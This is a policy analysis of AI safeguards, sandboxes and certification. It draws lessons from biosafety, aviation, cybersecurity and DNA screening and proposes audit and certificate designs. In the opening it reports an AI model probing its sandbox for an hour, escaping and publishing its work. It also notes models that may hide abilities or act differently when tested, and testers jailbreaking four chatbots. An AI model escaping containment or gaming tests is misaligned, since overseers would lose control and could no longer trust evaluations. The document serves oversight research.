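A sandbox that has contained every model so far may fail to contain the next one. OpenAI describes a model that spent an hour looking for a flaw in its sandbox, found one and published its work on a public site. Earlier models had faced the same restrictions and given up, so the sandbox's clean record had depended on models not trying for long enough.

Containment therefore has to pass a new test for each stronger model, and the test should give the model at least as much time as it will have in use, because persistence can matter as much as skill. In July, agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. One test per model may not be enough, because behavior changes during training. OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more common during one training run that contributed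 to the main July model. Changes to the surrounding software can also open a gap in containment, even if the model stays the same.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that some researchers think security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. OpenAI now agrees that it can't rely on sandboxes alone. In September, it also argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run with a frontier model.

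The best tester of a sandbox would be the model it is meant to hold, but nobody should run that model until the sandbox is ready, so developers have to retest with its predecessor. OpenAI partly makes up for this by giving its testing agents the code and configuration of the system they attack, which a confined model shouldn't have. Developers can only guess whether that advantage is as large as the jump in ability to the next model, and the jump may be largest in the cases where testing is most important.

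## Arguments from biosafety, aviation and cybersecurity

Direct evidence is so limited that much of the case for safeguards and containment relies on comparisons with other industries. Anthropic loosely modeled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens, and safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Critics use the same comparisons. David Robinson, who used to lead the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, argues that AI companies should be more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

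A comparison with biosafety, aviation or cybersecurity may be a good reason to copy a method, but it is a weaker reason to trust the copy as much as the original, because people may trust the original for reasons that don't apply to AI. Anyone testing the comparison should ask whether the original measures worked, what evidence shows that they did, and whether the conditions that helped them work also hold for AI.

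Five conditions matter most. Safety measures stay effective longer when no adversary is adapting to defeat them. Engineers learn what to fix from frequent, small failures. Old test results stay valid when the product is stable. Measurable outcomes, such as deaths per million flights, make it possible to tell whether the measures help. Independent inspectors can catch organizations that claim protections they don't have.

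### Biosafety levels

Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels. A level 3 laboratory is physically separate from other work and has double-door entry, filtered air and lower pressure inside, so that air flows inward. Level 4 may add backup air systems, treatment of liquid waste and pressurized suits. There is no single international scheme for certifying laboratories. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside engineers, a national authority or the institution's own biosafety committee may certify a laboratory, depending on the country.

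Engineers can test many laboratory containment measures directly, for example by measuring air pressure or checking a filter for leaks. Finding out how many infections the whole system prevents is much harder. A 1949 survey of about 5,000 laboratories found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths, and a 1976 update listed 3,921 infections. A study of the years 2000 to 2021 found only 309 incidents, eight of them fatal.

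These figures aren't comparable, so they don't show that biosafety levels succeeded. The 1949 researchers sent out questionnaires, while the recent study relied on published reports, and Garbuglia and colleagues think the true number is higher because reporting isn't mandatory. Nobody can calculate a reliable rate per laboratory either, because there is no complete international register of laboratories. One count found 110 level 4 facilities, another found 69 and the World Health Organization (WHO) found 43.

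Even when a laboratory infection is known, it may be unclear which measure failed. *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* notes that the cause often remains unknown or uncertain. *The Biosafety Research Road Map*, a joint project of the WHO, the World Organization for Animal Health and the policy institute Chatham House, found critical gaps in the evidence behind laboratory practices. Without that evidence, a laboratory may adopt inappropriate or excessive measures.

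Inspections fill only part of this gap. *Assessment of biorisk management systems in high containment laboratories* gives checklist scores for 32 laboratories in 18 European countries. Scores for the ventilation that forms part of the containment barrier ranged from 0.58 to a perfect 1.00. The checklist helps find missing protections, but it doesn't show that laboratories with higher scores had fewer infections.

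The failures also show how much containment depends on people. Staff made procedural errors in 69.3% of the incidents from 2000 to 2021. In the early 2000s, the SARS virus escaped from high-containment laboratories in six documented cases, four of them at the same biosafety level 3 laboratory in China and one at a level 4 laboratory in Taiwan. Investigators of a case in Singapore found poor training, poor records and problems with air filters. A biosafety level describes what a laboratory should have and do, so it gives little assurance if nobody checks the filters or trains the people who work there.

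### Aircraft certification

Aviation has much better outcome data. Before airlines can use a new type of aircraft, its manufacturer needs a *type certificate* from a regulator such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has to be satisfied that the design meets detailed safety requirements. Later design changes also need approval.

*Airline safety* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) estimated that a passenger's risk of being killed fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold improvement, even though the later period includes two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Certification can't explain all of the improvement, because pilot training, air traffic control, maintenance and accident investigation also got better. But the trend is strong evidence that the system as a whole works.

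Under FAA guidance, a failure that would cause a catastrophe should be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody could test this directly, since a single aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to accumulate that many hours. Engineers instead combine the failure rates of individual parts, many of which have long service records, and check that one fault can't disable several protections at once. The calculation is reliable only if its assumptions about those parts and about how pilots will respond are accurate.

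The 737 MAX shows what can happen when those assumptions are wrong. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it before crashes in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. The FAA had certified the aircraft in 2017, but had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees authorized to act on its behalf.

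*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, found that a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test but did not report it to the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they perceived potential undue pressure.

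Delegation can't be the whole explanation, because the FAA relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became safer. But it makes the regulator depend on people who may be punished for reporting problems. The FAA's response to the first crash was also inadequate. In December 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem, but the FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. After the second crash, the FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. It had the legal power to do so, and it could check the redesigned software before letting the aircraft fly again.

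### Cybersecurity certificates and the problem of selection

Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme launched in 2014, certifies five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, control of user accounts, protection against malicious software, and prompt security updates. In *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, Anne W explains that government investigators chose these protections after studying attacks on several large organizations. At least one of the five would have stopped each attack from progressing.

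For the basic certificate, an organization assesses itself, a board member signs the answers and an outside assessor reviews them. The higher certificate, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent technical testing. According to Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), 31,294 organizations were certified in the year to February 2024, and about a third of them also had the higher certificate.

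There is good evidence that the five protections block common attacks. *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015) examined 200 weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet and found that the protections dealt with 99% of them. Such, Ciholas and colleagues (2019) identified 137 weaknesses in a study of 20 smaller firms. The protections fully dealt with 69% of these and partly dealt with another 29%. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 45 breaches and identified points where protections could have helped. But none of these studies establishes how much holding a certificate reduces the number of successful attacks on organizations.

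Supporters of the scheme use insurance data to fill that gap. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that certified organizations made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than uncertified ones with the same insurance policy. A later figure was 92%, which a UK government minister cited in October 2024 when saying that the government could "now prove" that the scheme works.

The figures don't prove that, because organizations that seek a certificate may have been more careful to begin with (*selection*). Suppose the certificate has no effect, and each year 1% of careful firms and 10% of careless firms make a claim. If nine in ten certified firms are careful and nine in ten uncertified firms are careless, then 1.9% of certified firms and 9.1% of uncertified firms make a claim. The certified firms make 79% fewer claims, almost exactly the difference reported for 2022.

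Pye Tait Consulting's survey suggests that selection is a problem. It asked current and former certificate holders how far they would have adopted the protections without the scheme. Average answers for the five protections ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. Some organizations probably overstated their answers, as the evaluation acknowledges. But 26% of the scheme's users also followed ISO 27001, a more demanding international security standard, compared with 11% of organizations that had never been certified. The evaluation did not match the two groups on such differences or measure how many attacks succeeded against each.

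Selection probably doesn't explain everything, since 35% of users said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it. Researchers could get better evidence by comparing how firms' claims changed after a contract forced them to get certified with how claims changed at similar firms that faced no such requirement.

The survey gives little support to the minister's further claim that organizations that require their suppliers to get certified have fewer incidents involving suppliers. Of the organizations that used the scheme to manage risks from suppliers, 8% had noticed fewer incidents, 35% had not, and 57% found it too difficult to say.

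Selection can also make certified firms look worse. In the 2000s, TRUSTe sold websites a seal for good privacy practices. Edelman, in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, found that 5.4% of sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other popular sites. He used ratings from a company that he advised, which he disclosed. His explanation, in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, is that a seal attracts dishonest firms if they can get it without much checking. TRUSTe (2006) disputed the finding, saying that about 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful one had to make changes first. That rejection rate doesn't show that TRUSTe screened out the untrustworthy applicants.

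A more direct way to evaluate a certificate is to test the people who issue it. Businesses that accept payment cards must meet the card industry's security standard. All must complete questionnaires about their own security and pass regular remote scans, but only the largest must have an on-site audit. For *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) built an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws, 29 of which a remote scan should have been able to detect, and hired six scanning services to check it. All six certified the shop while it still had major flaws. In one version, the shop sent sensitive data without encryption.

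Rahaman and colleagues also scanned 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86% had flaws that should have disqualified them. The retailer Target was officially compliant when it lost the details of 40 million cards in 2013. These results show that a certificate gave customers and banks poor evidence that a business was meeting the standard's requirements. The requirements themselves may still be useful, since many businesses were not meeting them.

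### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can screen each order by comparing the requested sequence with a database of dangerous ones and checking who the customer is. Many belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members follow a common screening protocol. For most of the industry's history, companies have screened voluntarily and largely checked their own work.

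This case is the closest of the four to the classifiers around an AI model. In both, a filter has to pick out a few dangerous requests from many legitimate ones, and people can evade it by disguising their requests or trying another supplier. As with AI models, the lack of publicly known attacks is weak evidence that the filter works, so the best evidence comes from tests.

Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Current Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, ordered lightly disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. Screening that lets through so many of these orders can't provide much protection against someone who knows it exists. Some of the companies may still have acted lawfully and reasonably, since they were selling pieces of DNA rather than a working virus and may have trusted the customer. A survey of company policies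 could not have shown as much as this test, because many of these companies would have said truthfully that they screened their orders.

Later work suggests that the filters can improve quickly. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign 72 proteins of concern, producing more than 70,000 variants, and ran the sequences through four screening programs, some of which missed many of them. After updates, the programs caught an average of 97% of the variants judged most likely to still work. But the researchers didn't make the proteins, so they don't know how many would have been dangerous. The updated programs were also tested on a kind of disguise their developers already knew about, as were Anthropic's classifiers after retraining on old jailbreaks.

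### Five conditions compared

The table compares these cases with the two kinds of protection for AI models that depend most on the model's own behavior.

| Case | Adapting adversary | Frequent failures to learn from | Stable product | Measurable outcomes | Independent inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety levels | No for accidents, yes for theft | Yes, but many go unreported | Mostly | Poorly, with no reliable infection rate | Depends on the country |
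| Aircraft certification | Not for ordinary mechanical failures | Yes, mostly minor faults and near misses | Yes, and changes need approval | Yes, deaths per boarding | Yes, but partly delegated to manufacturers |
| Cybersecurity certificates | Yes | Yes, but firms may hide them | No | Partly, through breaches and insurance claims | Limited for basic certificates |
| DNA-order screening | Yes | Mostly in tests | Partly, as design tools keep changing | Detection rates, but not attacks prevented | Little |
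| AI deployment safeguards | Yes | Yes for jailbreaks and common misuse, no for catastrophes | No | Jailbreak rates, but not catastrophes prevented | Some, mostly by invitation |
| Confinement of AI agents | Yes, sometimes the agent itself | Several known escapes in 2026 | No | Detected escapes | Some, mostly by invitation |

Aircraft certification has the best outcome data and meets most of the conditions, while AI safeguards meet few. The table also suggests that DNA screening and cybersecurity are better guides than aviation to how AI safeguards will perform.

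Stelling and colleagues describe a further difference that the table can't show, which is that an AI system might hide dangerous abilities during a test or get around restrictions once in use. An aircraft wing responds to a load in the same way whether or not it is being inspected.

### What transfers from each case

Biosafety offers a useful way to organize protections, because a laboratory's biosafety level depends on both the pathogen's risk group and what staff will do with the pathogen. Similarly, a model practicing cyberattacks with its safeguards off may need stronger containment than the same model answering customers' questions. Under ISO 35001, the international standard for managing biological risks, laboratories must also conduct a full review when they introduce a new pathogen, and watch for repeated minor malfunctions that may precede a major failure. OpenAI had several such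 warnings before the Hugging Face break-in.

The familiarity of biosafety levels doesn't justify trusting an AI safety level. Researchers haven't reliably measured how many infections biosafety levels prevent. AI containment also faces problems that biological containment doesn't. OpenAI's agents looked for flaws in their containment, which pathogens don't do, and a sandbox that held one model may not hold the next, whereas a filter will keep stopping particles of a given size if staff maintain it.

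AI companies could adopt aviation's explicit limits on risk, approval of significant changes, and thorough investigation of accidents and near misses. The FAA's power to ground aircraft is also worth copying, although the delay in grounding the MAX after its first crash shows that having the power isn't enough. AI companies can't yet put numbers on risk as confidently as aviation does, because they don't have long service records for each safeguard and, as shown earlier, attacks that get past one layer may be especially likely to get past the next. The MAX also shows the danger of relying on a developer's own staff to report unwelcome results, which AI companies do even more than aircraft manufacturers.

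Lessons from cybersecurity apply most directly to protecting model weights, which sit on computers that need ordinary security. Installing updates promptly and controlling accounts tightly should help an AI company for the same reasons they help a bank. But Cyber Essentials targets common, unsophisticated attacks, so even a perfect record against those would reveal little about protection from a foreign intelligence service. For classifiers and sandboxes, Rahaman and colleagues' method is more useful. Before anyone relies on assessors' verdict about a real system, an outside body could plant known weaknesses in a test system and see whether the assessors find them.

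DNA screening supports using filters and rapid repairs, but its test results are a reason not to assume that a filter works just because it exists. AI companies could run the seeded tests described earlier in much the same way. One company's safeguards can only do so much in either field, because a buyer refused by a careful DNA supplier may find a careless one, and a blocked user can switch to another AI model.

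Comparisons with these fields are a reasonable starting point when no direct data exist, and waiting for proof before adopting sensible protections would be reckless. A company choosing its first security measures should prefer ones that have worked elsewhere to new ones. But an analogy is much weaker support for a claim that the remaining risk is acceptable. Once someone has tested the AI system directly, the results should usually count for more than the comparison, particularly if the safeguards failed.

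OpenAI concedes that its safety cases will struggle to match the rigor of those in aviation and nuclear power. By November 2026, it was requiring stronger evidence throughout training that its models behave as intended. That evidence has to come from AI systems, because aviation's safety record can't show how AI models behave.

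## What would justify certifying a fixed set of measures

An outside body could use evidence from AI systems to issue a *certification*, a formal statement that a system meets a written specification. In the simplest version, the specification would be a fixed list of safeguards and containment measures, and every company that adopted all of them would get a certificate. Customers, insurers and regulators could then rely on the certificate instead of judging each company's safety reports themselves.

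### Presence, process and protection

An inspector can certify three quite different things.

| What the inspector certifies | How to check it | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Presence: the company has the listed measures | Examine settings, equipment and logs | That the measures work |
| Process: the company followed a set procedure | Read records and interview staff | That the procedure led to good decisions or a safe system |
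| Protection: the system reached a stated level under test | Pay skilled people to attack the exact system in use | That it would resist other attackers, or still resist after a change |

People can easily mistake a certificate that safeguards are in place for a certificate that they work. Many of the DNA suppliers described earlier could have shown an inspector that they screened their orders, yet they shipped the influenza fragments.

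Companies can already have their processes for managing AI certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), auditors for the standard check whether management processes exist. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) adds that the standard is not a technical specification for any individual AI system. OpenAI's staff investigated the alert of June 27, 2026 but let the test continue. An auditor who checked only whether they had investigated it would have found that they had.

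Checking that a measure is present is usually cheapest, because many measures leave records that an inspector can read in days. Testing how well a measure protects costs much more, because skilled attackers need weeks. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate with "very high uncertainty" that an audit lasting from several weeks to a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000. They estimate $1 million or more for a deeper audit, and several million dollars a year for one with continuous access. These figures are for whole audits, which could combine all three kinds of check. The largest developers could easily afford them, but small developers might not be able to.

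### Six conditions for relying on a certificate

A certificate should name the hazard, the attacker and the greatest acceptable risk. Otherwise nobody can judge whether a pass mark is high enough. Companies increasingly name the hazard and the attacker, but not the risk they would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues suggest, as an example, a less than 1% chance of more than $500 million in damage per year. A regulator could set the tolerance, so this condition is fairly easy to meet on paper. But a poorly chosen hazard can still make a certificate useless. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

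The specification also has to be detailed enough to inspect. A requirement to "use classifiers" would cover both a good filter and a useless one. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes certifying a frozen configuration of the model version, instructions, tools, memory and resource limits. A digital fingerprint of the files identifies the configuration and changes if the files do. Companies' policies are often least specific about their most dangerous models. In the versions that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Anthropic detailed the deployment measures for its lower safety level but gave only general aims for ASL-3. G42 defined measures for its first three levels but not for the fourth.

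Some details have to stay secret because they would help attackers, but more than one body should be able to see them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* criticizes a June 2026 US executive order under which the director of the National Security Agency both sets a classified threshold for cyber capabilities and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency has the information to catch a mistake.

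The certifier then needs tests showing that systems with the measures resist attack better than the same systems without them, the comparison that Bowen and colleagues recommend. This condition has the best support today, including Anthropic's tests of its classifiers and Amazon's study of attack planning. But those tests measured answers or written plans, so they don't show how many attacks the measures would prevent.

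Certifying a fixed list requires more of this evidence, because someone has to know which measures on it matter. Ten measures can be combined in 1,024 ways. Testing the full list, no measures, and the list with each measure removed in turn would take twelve tests, and only automated attacks are cheap enough to run that many times. Sharma and colleagues did a small version of this when they added Anthropic's layers one at a time.

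Testers who didn't build the measures should be able to repeat the result. Outsiders have found serious weaknesses in many systems, but mostly by running their own attacks, and few have repeated a company's test. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25% and the other ten companies 10% or less for outside replication of safeguard and security tests. There is also no agreed method to repeat. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that nobody has set a standard for a rigorous audit.

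Certifying a fixed list also requires evidence that its results carry over to other models and products, and the evidence so far mostly suggests that they don't. AISI's results varied widely between companies, and even between kinds of harm on a single model. To test a list directly, a regulator could ask ten developers to implement it and have the same outsiders attack all ten systems. Even if all ten passed, the regulator could conclude with 95% confidence only that at least 74% of similar developers would pass. Certifying one tested system doesn't require this evidence, which is a strong reason to start with individual systems.

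Finally, a certificate has to expire, and the certifier has to withdraw it early if something important changes, such as the model reaching a new capability level or the company failing to repair a universal jailbreak. Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which a certificate lists the assumptions behind it and stops being valid when one of them fails. They suggest examining slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, reviewing each major release or incident, and monitoring settings continuously. They say nobody has yet agreed how large a change should require a new certificate. A few companies already use similar triggers for their own tests. Naver, for example, promised to evaluate its models every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold.

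Current evidence therefore comes close to supporting a short-lived certificate for a particular system, if a regulator sets the tolerance and outsiders run the test. It doesn't support the claim that any model with a given list of measures is safe enough.

### The case for a fixed list

A fixed list still has advantages. Companies know in advance what they have to do, and customers can compare companies on the same items. Inspectors can check most of it without handling dangerous information or estimating how many people might try to build a weapon.

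Certifying a fixed set of measures would help most with the weakest developers. Naver described no containment measures in its policy, and xAI stated only that it had "appropriate" security standards. Their actual security may be better than their policies suggest, and an inspector could check it against a fixed list. A regulator could also raise the minimum a long way just by requiring what the better policies already promise. The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme is a good precedent for a short list that blocks most common attacks.

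### The case against it

Attackers can read the list of certified measures and will look for what it omits. Capabilities can also advance beyond what those measures can contain, as they did with OpenAI's sandboxes.

A fixed list of required measures can even hold back better protection. In early 2025, a reasonable list might have required separate classifiers for inputs and outputs, as in Anthropic's first system. By January 2026, Anthropic had replaced that pair with a better system, its exchange classifier, which would have failed an inspection based on the old list.

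Companies may also game the test. Suppose a system wrongly helps with 1% of harmful requests in English and 10% in other languages, and half of attackers' requests are in English. Its true failure rate is 5.5%. If the company persuades the certifier to test 90% of requests in English, the measured rate falls to 1.9% with no change to the system. deVadoss suggests comparing the mix that a company declares with its real traffic and penalizing the difference. He proves that no finite penalty makes complete honesty the most profitable choice, though a larger one limits how much a company can hide. This remedy works best for common uses, because real attempts to build weapons are so rare that a certifier can learn little from traffic about how the next attacker will behave.

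### Versioned lists and safety cases

A fairly simple fix for some of these problems is to give each list a version number and an end date, and to require companies to pass an attack test as well. The list would set the minimum, and the test would decide whether the measures were strong enough. A company could replace a listed measure with a better one if the whole system still passed. In effect, the pass mark would be a control threshold. The testers would also need freedom to choose new attacks, and Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to define their own criteria. But someone would still have to update the list, and a regulator that took two years to do so would be certifying obsolete protections.

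The main alternative is a safety case for each system. The developer can explain an unusual design, address threats that no list covers and revise the argument when circumstances change. Clymer and colleagues describe a safety case as "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification". The developer must also connect its safeguards to an estimate of risk, which a list doesn't require.

However, safety cases are hard to compare because each developer chooses how to frame its argument. Reviewers also need enough expertise to notice what is missing. Cautious assumptions can make up for weak evidence, but Clymer and colleagues warn that too much caution would be like "crying wolf" and burden companies needlessly.

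For a model that could modestly help a novice, a versioned list of measures with an attack test is probably enough, and smaller developers could afford it more easily than a safety case. A model near OpenAI's "Critical" level should also need a safety case, because nobody has enough experience with such models to write a reliable list. The certifier should still require the basic list, because a persuasive safety case doesn't make up for security failures such as leaving the model's weights on a laptop.

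### Can outside verification replace publication and proof?

Under the scoring system used by Stelling and colleagues, companies can earn credit for their measures without publishing them. Normally, 60% of a company's score for its deployment or containment measures depends on how precisely it defines them, and 40% on its proof that they are sufficient. If its process for outside verification scores higher than this weighted average, the verification score replaces it. A company that published no measures and no proof would normally get 0%, but it would get 90% if its verification process scored 90%.

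Auditors are useful because they can examine what a company actually does, including details it can't safely publish. Stelling and colleagues also ask how the company chose its experts and, for deployment measures, want the experts' reports made public with sensitive parts removed. But they acknowledge that their method can't detect when an auditor doesn't have enough expertise or independence.

Outside verification should be able to replace full publication, but not the specification or the proof. An auditor has to compare the system with something, so a detailed specification must exist even if only a few people can read it. And if nobody knows how to show that a classifier is strong enough, an auditor can't show it either. The public version should at least state the hazard, the pass marks, the amount of testing and the auditor's conclusion. The rule hasn't mattered in practice so far,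 because no company's verification score was higher than its average score for definition and proof.

### A sample certificate

The following certificate is for an invented model that its developer offers to the public through an app and a programming interface. As in the earlier invented example, an unguarded model adds 46.8 expected deaths a year.

| Item | Requirement | Where the number comes from |
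|---|---|---|
| System | One model version with its classifiers, thresholds and account rules, identified by a digital fingerprint | |
| Exclusions | Vetted users with fewer restrictions, cyberattacks, and theft of weights by states | Judgement about what the tests can cover |
| Hazard and attacker | Novices with less than $30,000 who try to make a known pathogen | Clymer and colleagues' definition of a novice |
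| Risk tolerance | At most 10 added deaths a year, on average | Political judgement |
| Listed measures | Input and output checks on all covered accounts, account bans, stored records, rapid repairs, and two-person approval for access to weights | Judgement, based on current practice |
| Test without the measures | Ten testers all get a full set of answers within 5 hours | Judgement |
| Test with the measures | At most one of 46 skilled testers gets a full set of answers within 50 hours | Calculated from a 10% limit, which is a judgement |
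| Account bans | In a separate test, replacing banned accounts takes at least 100 hours on average | Calculated from the risk tolerance |
| Repairs | Within five days of learning of a universal jailbreak | Calculated from the risk tolerance |
| Legitimate use | The system blocks at most 38 of 1,000 harmless requests from working biologists | Calculated from a 5% limit, which is a judgement |
| Monthly check | The classifiers ran on all 300 randomly chosen exchanges from each type of account | Calculated from a 1% limit, which is a judgement |
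| Validity | Six months | Judgement |

The 50 hours, 100 hours and five days match the strongest safeguards in the earlier example, which left 7.8 added deaths a year, within the tolerance of 10. If a public jailbreak were always available, attackers could skip the search and the figure would rise to about 11, so the certificate must also limit how often public jailbreaks are available. If they worked on one day in five, the upper end of Anthropic's forecast, a simple weighted average gives about 8.5 added deaths a year. All these figures depend on invented inputs, so a real certificate should include its own inputs for others to dispute.

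Running the test without the measures confirms that the model can answer the questions and that the questions are fair. The main test uses skilled testers instead of novices, which makes it stricter, but each tester has only 50 hours, and a real attacker might have months.

The certifier chooses 46 testers so that a weak system will rarely pass. If *p* is the chance that a tester succeeds within 50 hours, and *n* testers work independently, the chance that at most one of them succeeds is:

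P(pass) = (1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

With 46 testers, a system with a true rate of 10% would pass 4.8% of the time, one with a rate of 5% would pass 32% of the time, and one with a rate of 1% would pass 92% of the time. A developer therefore needs a system far better than the limit to be confident of getting the certificate. The main test takes up to 2,300 hours, which would cost $460,000 at an assumed $200 an hour.

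A company that fails could keep retaking the test until it passed by luck. After ten attempts, a system with a true rate of 10% would have a 39% chance of having passed at least once. deVadoss analyzes a rule that halves the allowed chance of a mistaken pass with each attempt. If the first attempt allows 5%, the total stays below 10% however often the company tries. With 46 testers, the system would pass a second or third attempt only if no tester succeeded, and a fourth attempt would need at least 49 testers. This protects the public but eventually makes it very hard for even a good system to pass. deVadoss's alternative restores some of the allowance whenever the certifier issues a certificate. That works better for a product with many updates, but it limits the share of certificates issued by mistake, not the chance of ever issuing one by mistake. He tested these methods only in simulations,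 not on any language model.

The monthly check uses real traffic because models may behave differently when they suspect a test. In an August 2026 experiment described by Krywko, the nonprofit AI lab Transluce changed who the user appeared to be and kept the task the same. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI companies. deVadoss proposes choosing the exchanges at random and locking in the choice before they happen, in a form that the company can't read and the evaluator can't change, so neither the company nor the model knows which exchanges will count. The check can show whether the classifiers are running and how often they block legitimate users. Measuring resistance to weapons requests still requires hired attackers or seeded accounts, because such requests are too rare in ordinary traffic.

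The certifier samples each type of account separately, because a failure in a small group, such as Anthropic's contractors, can have little effect on the overall average. If contractors produced 1% of the traffic, a random sample would need about 30,000 exchanges to include 300 of theirs.

Several events would end the certificate early.

| Event | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Someone changes a covered file | Suspension until the certifier decides whether a partial or full retest is needed |
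| The model reaches a higher capability level, even through new tools or extra training | Withdrawal and a new assessment |
| A universal jailbreak still works five days after the developer learns of it | Suspension until the developer repairs it |
| Public universal jailbreaks work on more than 36 days in the six months | Withdrawal |
| The classifiers are off for any type of covered account for more than 24 hours | Suspension and an investigation |
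| Someone steals the weights | Withdrawal |

The 36-day figure is one-fifth of six months, and the 24-hour figure is a judgement. The capability trigger may matter most because the original calculation is based on an assumed amount of help from the model. A more capable model could make an attacker's five days of access much more dangerous, even if its safeguards were just as hard to defeat.

The certificate should also state what happens to users during a suspension. The developer could send biology questions to a weaker model, as Anthropic does when it blocks a request, and leave everything else running. deVadoss shows that if a regulator counts only the AI system's failures, shutting the system down will always look better, even when the replacement is worse for users than the failures would have been. The regulator should therefore also count the legitimate work the suspension blocks.

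### What inspectors could certify today

Certifiers could start with the claims in the middle column of the next table, if the company gives them enough access. Each result would apply only to the system and period tested.

| Measure | Certifiable now | Not yet certifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The share of a hidden set of harmful prompts that the model refuses | The share of real attackers who would fail |
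| Classifiers | That they run on every covered account, and that one version withstood a stated amount of attack | That the same design would protect another company's model |
| Monitoring and bans | How many seeded test accounts the company caught, and how quickly | The share of all misuse it catches |
| Rapid repairs | The time between a report and a working repair | That the repair will stop new attacks |
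| Trusted access | That the company checked users' identities and applied its limits | That vetted users won't misuse the model |
| Weight security | That access controls and limits on outgoing data are in place | Resistance to a top-priority operation by a leading state |
| Confinement of agents | That staff closed the known escape routes and can stop a run within a set time | That the sandbox will hold a more capable model |
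| Filtered training data | That the developer removed specified material before training | That a determined attacker couldn't restore the knowledge |

Existing research methods, such as attacking the same measures on several companies' models, could move some claims to the middle column. A certificate for confinement should still expire whenever a more capable model arrives, because each such model needs a new test.

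## Who could certify, with what access and under which laws

Inspectors can check many of these claims only if the developer gives them access. Developers have mostly granted it by invitation, under private contracts they negotiated themselves. A certifier may be lenient with a company that can withdraw access, edit the findings or hire a more agreeable certifier next time.

### What a certifier needs

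Few organizations have all the skills needed to certify safeguards. Attacking a classifier requires skilled jailbreak writers, judging the model's answers requires biologists or security engineers, and checking weight security requires people who break into networks. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole result.

The certifier also needs the model without its safeguards to measure how much help the safeguards remove. It needs logs to confirm that the system it tested is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues want tests to run in secure environments where the company can't watch, and want companies to promise not to train on the test questions. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

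Outsiders can test a public product without the company's cooperation. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators got past the safeguards of all four within 12 hours and obtained information that could help someone plan an attack. Secret testing has the advantage that companies can't prepare for it. But the investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to complete the plans, so the test doesn't show how much the models contributed. GAO acknowledged that it had run too few trials for statistical significance.

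Evaluators get freedom to publish their findings less often than they get access. None of the twelve policies that Stelling and colleagues scored promised not to interfere with evaluators' findings. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors and record its objections, but not change the conclusions. The public could get a redacted report, while the company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would get the full one.

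The certifier's income also can't depend on whether the company passes. Banning payment by result helps, but an auditor may still soften its findings to win the next contract. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. If all clients paid the same, an auditor would need at least ten to meet the 10% limit, or seven to meet the 15% limit. Only twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, so an auditor working only for such companies would need most of them as clients. Brundage and colleagues concede that the limit may have to be higher for AI, or that auditors may need other kinds of customers.

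### Four levels of assurance

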